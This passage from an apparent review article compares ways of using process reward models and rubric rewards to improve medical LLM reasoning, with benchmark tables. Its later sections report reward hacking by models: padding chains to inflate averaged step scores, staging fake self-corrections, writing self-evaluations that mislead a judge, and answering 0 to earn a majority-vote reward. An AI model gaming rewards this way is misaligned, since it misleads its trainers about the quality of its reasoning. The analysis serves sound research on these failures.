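| 3 | B | 0.5 |

Best-of-N picks A because chain 1 has the highest score. Self-consistency ignores the scores and picks B by two votes to one. The *weighted vote*, which the earlier version of MedS3 called Vote-Sum, gives A a total of 0.9 and B 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so it also picks B. If the two B chains had scored 0.4 each, B's total would have been 0.8 and the weighted vote would have picked A.

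Best-of-N is fragile because one inflated score can decide the answer. Suppose a PRM mistakenly gives a near-perfect score to 2% of wrong chains. If 32 of 64 chains are wrong and the mistakes are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one wrong chain gets such a score. In a weighted vote, that chain's score would still have to exceed the combined scores of all the chains that reach the right answer.

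### What the scores add to a plain vote

Yun and colleagues sampled 64 chains per question from three models with 8 billion parameters and used Med-PRM, trained on labels from a judge with retrieved documents, to choose among them. These are accuracies on four-option MedQA:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | UltraMedical | Meerkat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, on average | 68.8% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Self-consistency | 74.9% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
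| Best-of-N | 77.0% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Weighted vote | 78.2% | 79.9% | 80.4% |

Voting alone accounts for about two-thirds of Llama's improvement. The step scores add another 3.4 points, or about 43 of the 1,273 questions.

The scores may be more useful when answers are free text, because voting works less well if chains word the same diagnosis differently. On open-ended cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Llama reached 49.2% with self-consistency, 53.3% with the weighted vote and 57.5% with best-of-N. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 120 cases, which would make best-of-N's lead over the weighted vote five cases.

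Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test with the PRM they had trained on MedPRMBench, again with 64 chains per question:

| Model writing the chains | Exam | Self-consistency | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 75.10% | 73.06% | 76.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedMCQA | 62.59% | 61.22% | 62.85% |
| Meerkat 8B | MedQA | 75.81% | 70.07% | 76.04% |
| Meerkat 8B | MedMCQA | 62.71% | 60.46% | 63.23% |
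| UltraMedical 8B | MedQA | 78.00% | 78.79% | 79.10% |
| UltraMedical 8B | MedMCQA | 66.24% | 65.67% | 66.77% |

The weighted vote beats the plain vote in all six settings, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only the largest gain remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Best-of-N does worse than the plain vote in five of the six settings, so this PRM is useful for weighting votes but not as a substitute for voting.

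Med-TIV, the verifier that searches the literature while it judges a whole chain, seems to do much better. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA, but these are *relative* gains over a single chain from Qwen2.5 7B. In percentage points, MedQA accuracy rose by 14.3, from 60.96% to 75.26%, and a plain vote already reached 66.38%. On MedXpertQA, accuracy rose by 3.9 points, from 12.15% to 16.04%. (The ablation in the same paper gives only 70.54% for MedQA, apparently from a different setup.)

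Med-TIV's verifier started from Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 70.9% of MedQA questions correctly unaided. It could therefore probably answer many questions that the model writing the chains could not. When the stronger Qwen2.5 32B wrote the chains, a plain vote reached 75.26% and Med-TIV added only 0.70 points.

Zhang and colleagues also say that Med-TIV needs an eighth as many chains as Med-PRM, since it does better with four than Med-PRM does with 32. That comparison counts only the computation used to write the chains. Checking each chain takes more computation with Med-TIV, which writes an analysis and may search several times, than with an ordinary PRM, which only has to read the chain.

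### Exams that stronger models already pass

None of these three teams tested a chain-writing model with more than 32 billion parameters. Yun and colleagues' 2025 comparison table gives 93.95% on MedQA for o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from OpenAI. *FaithMed* quotes 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model. The best result with Med-PRM is 80.35%, so a hospital that only wanted better exam answers would have gained more by switching models than by adding a verifier.

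Harder exams leave more room for improvement. In the same comparison, *FaithMed* reports 39.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42.9% for DeepSeek-R1 on MedXpertQA. But step scores have helped little on that exam so far. MedS3, for example, gained 0.2 points. Exam accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use step verifiers with the strongest models. A better reason would be to catch dangerous or unsupported steps in chains that reach the right answer.

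### Training on high-scoring chains

The simplest way to train with step scores is to have the model imitate the chains that score best. Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the chains that Med-PRM ranked highest, leaving out questions the model always got right.

The trained model reportedly reached 79.18% on MedQA using the weighted vote over 64 chains, 10.39 points above a single chain from the original model (68.79%). A single chain from the trained model was right 67.22% of the time, slightly less often than one from the original. When both models used the weighted vote, training added only 0.94 points, so nearly all of the reported gain came from the vote.

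### FaithMed: rewarding each step for how it uses evidence

*FaithMed* uses step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model answers medical questions in steps, each ending in either a search or an answer. Clinicians helped to write 26 yes-or-no criteria based on the five parts of evidence-based medicine, and the team tested them on 300 chains from a stronger model. A program flagged a criterion for

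- merging if its results correlated above 0.70 with another's
- removal if more than 95% or fewer than 5% of cases met it
- rewriting if it didn't apply in more than 80% of cases

Three rounds left 15 criteria, three for each part, and a medical expert made the final edits. The criteria that apply to a step depend on what the model is doing:

| Part | Applies to | One of its criteria |
|---|---|---|
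| Ask | The first step | States the specific question to settle |
| Acquire | Steps that search | The query keeps details that could change the answer |
| Appraise | Steps after a search that found something | Cited claims match the passages |
| Apply | The same steps | Compares the patient with those in the passage |
| Assess | The step that answers | Admits uncertainty where evidence is weak |

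In the throat case, a search for "treatment of streptococcal pharyngitis" would fail the Acquire criterion in the table. Adding "after penicillin anaphylaxis" would meet the criterion and make the search more likely to find the exception.

A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each criterion 1 or 0. Each mark then counts relative to those of comparable steps:

centred score = mark − average mark of comparable steps on that criterion

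process reward = average centred score over the criteria that apply

If half of the comparable searches keep the allergy in the query, a search that keeps it gets +0.5 on that criterion and one that omits it gets −0.5. The program rescales the process rewards within the group to obtain a process advantage, and adds this to the advantage from the final answer:

advantage of step = answer advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

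The answer advantage still outweighs the process advantage. A good search with a process advantage of +1, in a chain with an answer advantage of −1, gets a combined advantage of −0.95. But when all eight attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, the answer advantage is zero and only the process advantage contributes to training. This may explain why such a small process weight has a visible effect.

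### Better accuracy, with a missing comparison

The table gives average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. "Imitation" means the model first learned from chains written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the model can search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Answer reward only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer reward and one process score per chain | 41.5% | 56.8% |
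| Answer reward and step scores (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| Imitation, then answer reward only | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Imitation, then answer reward and step scores | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Training with step scores as well as final answers gains 6.8 and 4.7 points over training on answers alone. These gains average to the 5.8 points reported in the paper's abstract, but its introduction gives 10.8, which the results don't support. Using a single process score for the whole chain adds almost nothing, probably because an early search is then credited or blamed for how later steps used the evidence.

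After imitation training, the step scores add only 1.1 and 2.1 points, so good examples alone may provide much of the same benefit. The gain is also uneven across benchmarks. For the 4B model, more than half of it comes from MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. But accuracy on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

The 4B model's average rubric score across the five parts also rose, from 35.1% of applicable criteria to 50.7%. Searching improved most, from 30.2% to 53.9%. But the paper gives no rubric scores for the model trained on answers alone. That model may also have learned to search and cite better, so it isn't clear how much of the 15.6-point gain came from the step scores.

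### Meeting the criteria without reasoning better

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the training rewards and apparently also graded the trained model, since the published rubric scores match its verdicts. A newer Gemini model gave nearly the same average score, and the mean kappa between the two judges was 0.52. This is somewhat reassuring, but both judges belong to the same family and used the same criteria, and the paper reports no scores from the newer judge for the untrained model.

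Models could also easily satisfy some criteria superficially. One criterion requires a visible self-correction: the model must name a tempting diagnosis, find a clue against it and change its mind. A model can pass by staging a mistake and correcting it, but it fails if it reasons correctly from the start. *FaithMed* acknowledges that models may learn to meet the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. Its side-by-side examples can't show whether this happened, because the paper selects good responses from FaithMed and poorer ones from the untrained model.

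There is direct evidence that models can exploit step rewards in medicine. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) describes training on MedQA with a reward equal to the *average* PRM score of a chain's steps. The reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell. Averaging lets a model dilute a bad step instead of fixing it:

three steps: (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.70

the same chain with six more steps at 0.95: (8 × 0.95 + 0.20) / 9 = 0.87

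Using the minimum blocks this trick, since both chains then score 0.20. A model could still learn to phrase a bad step so that the PRM overrates it.

Other evidence comes from rubrics that score whole responses. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on an additive rubric for clinical consultations covered more of the listed points but met fewer of the physicians' criteria. Two language-model judges compared its answers with those of the untrained model, without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues in which models wrote long self-evaluations that misled the rubric judge. Worryingly, some of FaithMed's Assess criteria call for similar self-evaluations.

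*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a test that would suit FaithMed. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade the same responses. If one judge is always harsher, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning the training judge's preferences.

Rewards that don't rely on a judge can also fail. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions and rewarded agreement with the majority answer. The model learned to answer 0 to everything. In one chain it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward. Voting works for choosing among independent attempts, but using it as a reward encourages the model to make its attempts agree. Even a reward for matching the answer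 key has a flaw, because a derived answer earns the same reward as a guess that the model then checks. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages shortcuts on science benchmarks, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

### Better answers are not the same evidence as better reasoning

A verifier can become better at judging steps and worse at choosing exam answers. Suppose a model writes four chains for the throat case. Three recommend amoxicillin and correctly answer acute rheumatic fever. The fourth names no drug and wrongly answers kidney inflammation. A PRM scores the first three chains 0.2 each because amoxicillin conflicts with the patient's allergy, but it misses the error in the fourth and scores it 0.7.

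The weighted vote gives the right answer 0.6 and the wrong one 0.7, so it fails a question that a plain vote gets right. The right answer lost weight because the PRM detected a step that could kill the patient, so a PRM that missed the allergy would have scored better on the exam.

The two medical PRMs show a similar reversal, in which the one that was better at detecting errors helped less with choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues' PRM was far better than Med-PRM at telling planted errors from correct steps. But in choosing among Llama 3.1 8B's MedQA answers, Med-PRM improved on the plain vote by 3.4 points and the other PRM by 1.0. The comparison is loose, because each team sampled its own chains, Med-PRM probably had no documents in the error test, and each PRM did better on the task closer to its training.

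To test whether step rewards improve reasoning, researchers could take questions that a FaithMed model and an answer-only model both answer correctly, and have physicians mark unsupported or unsafe steps without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing only correct answers would separate better reasoning from more accurate answers. The work on Chem-R-Faithful came closer to this by counting fabricated structural claims.
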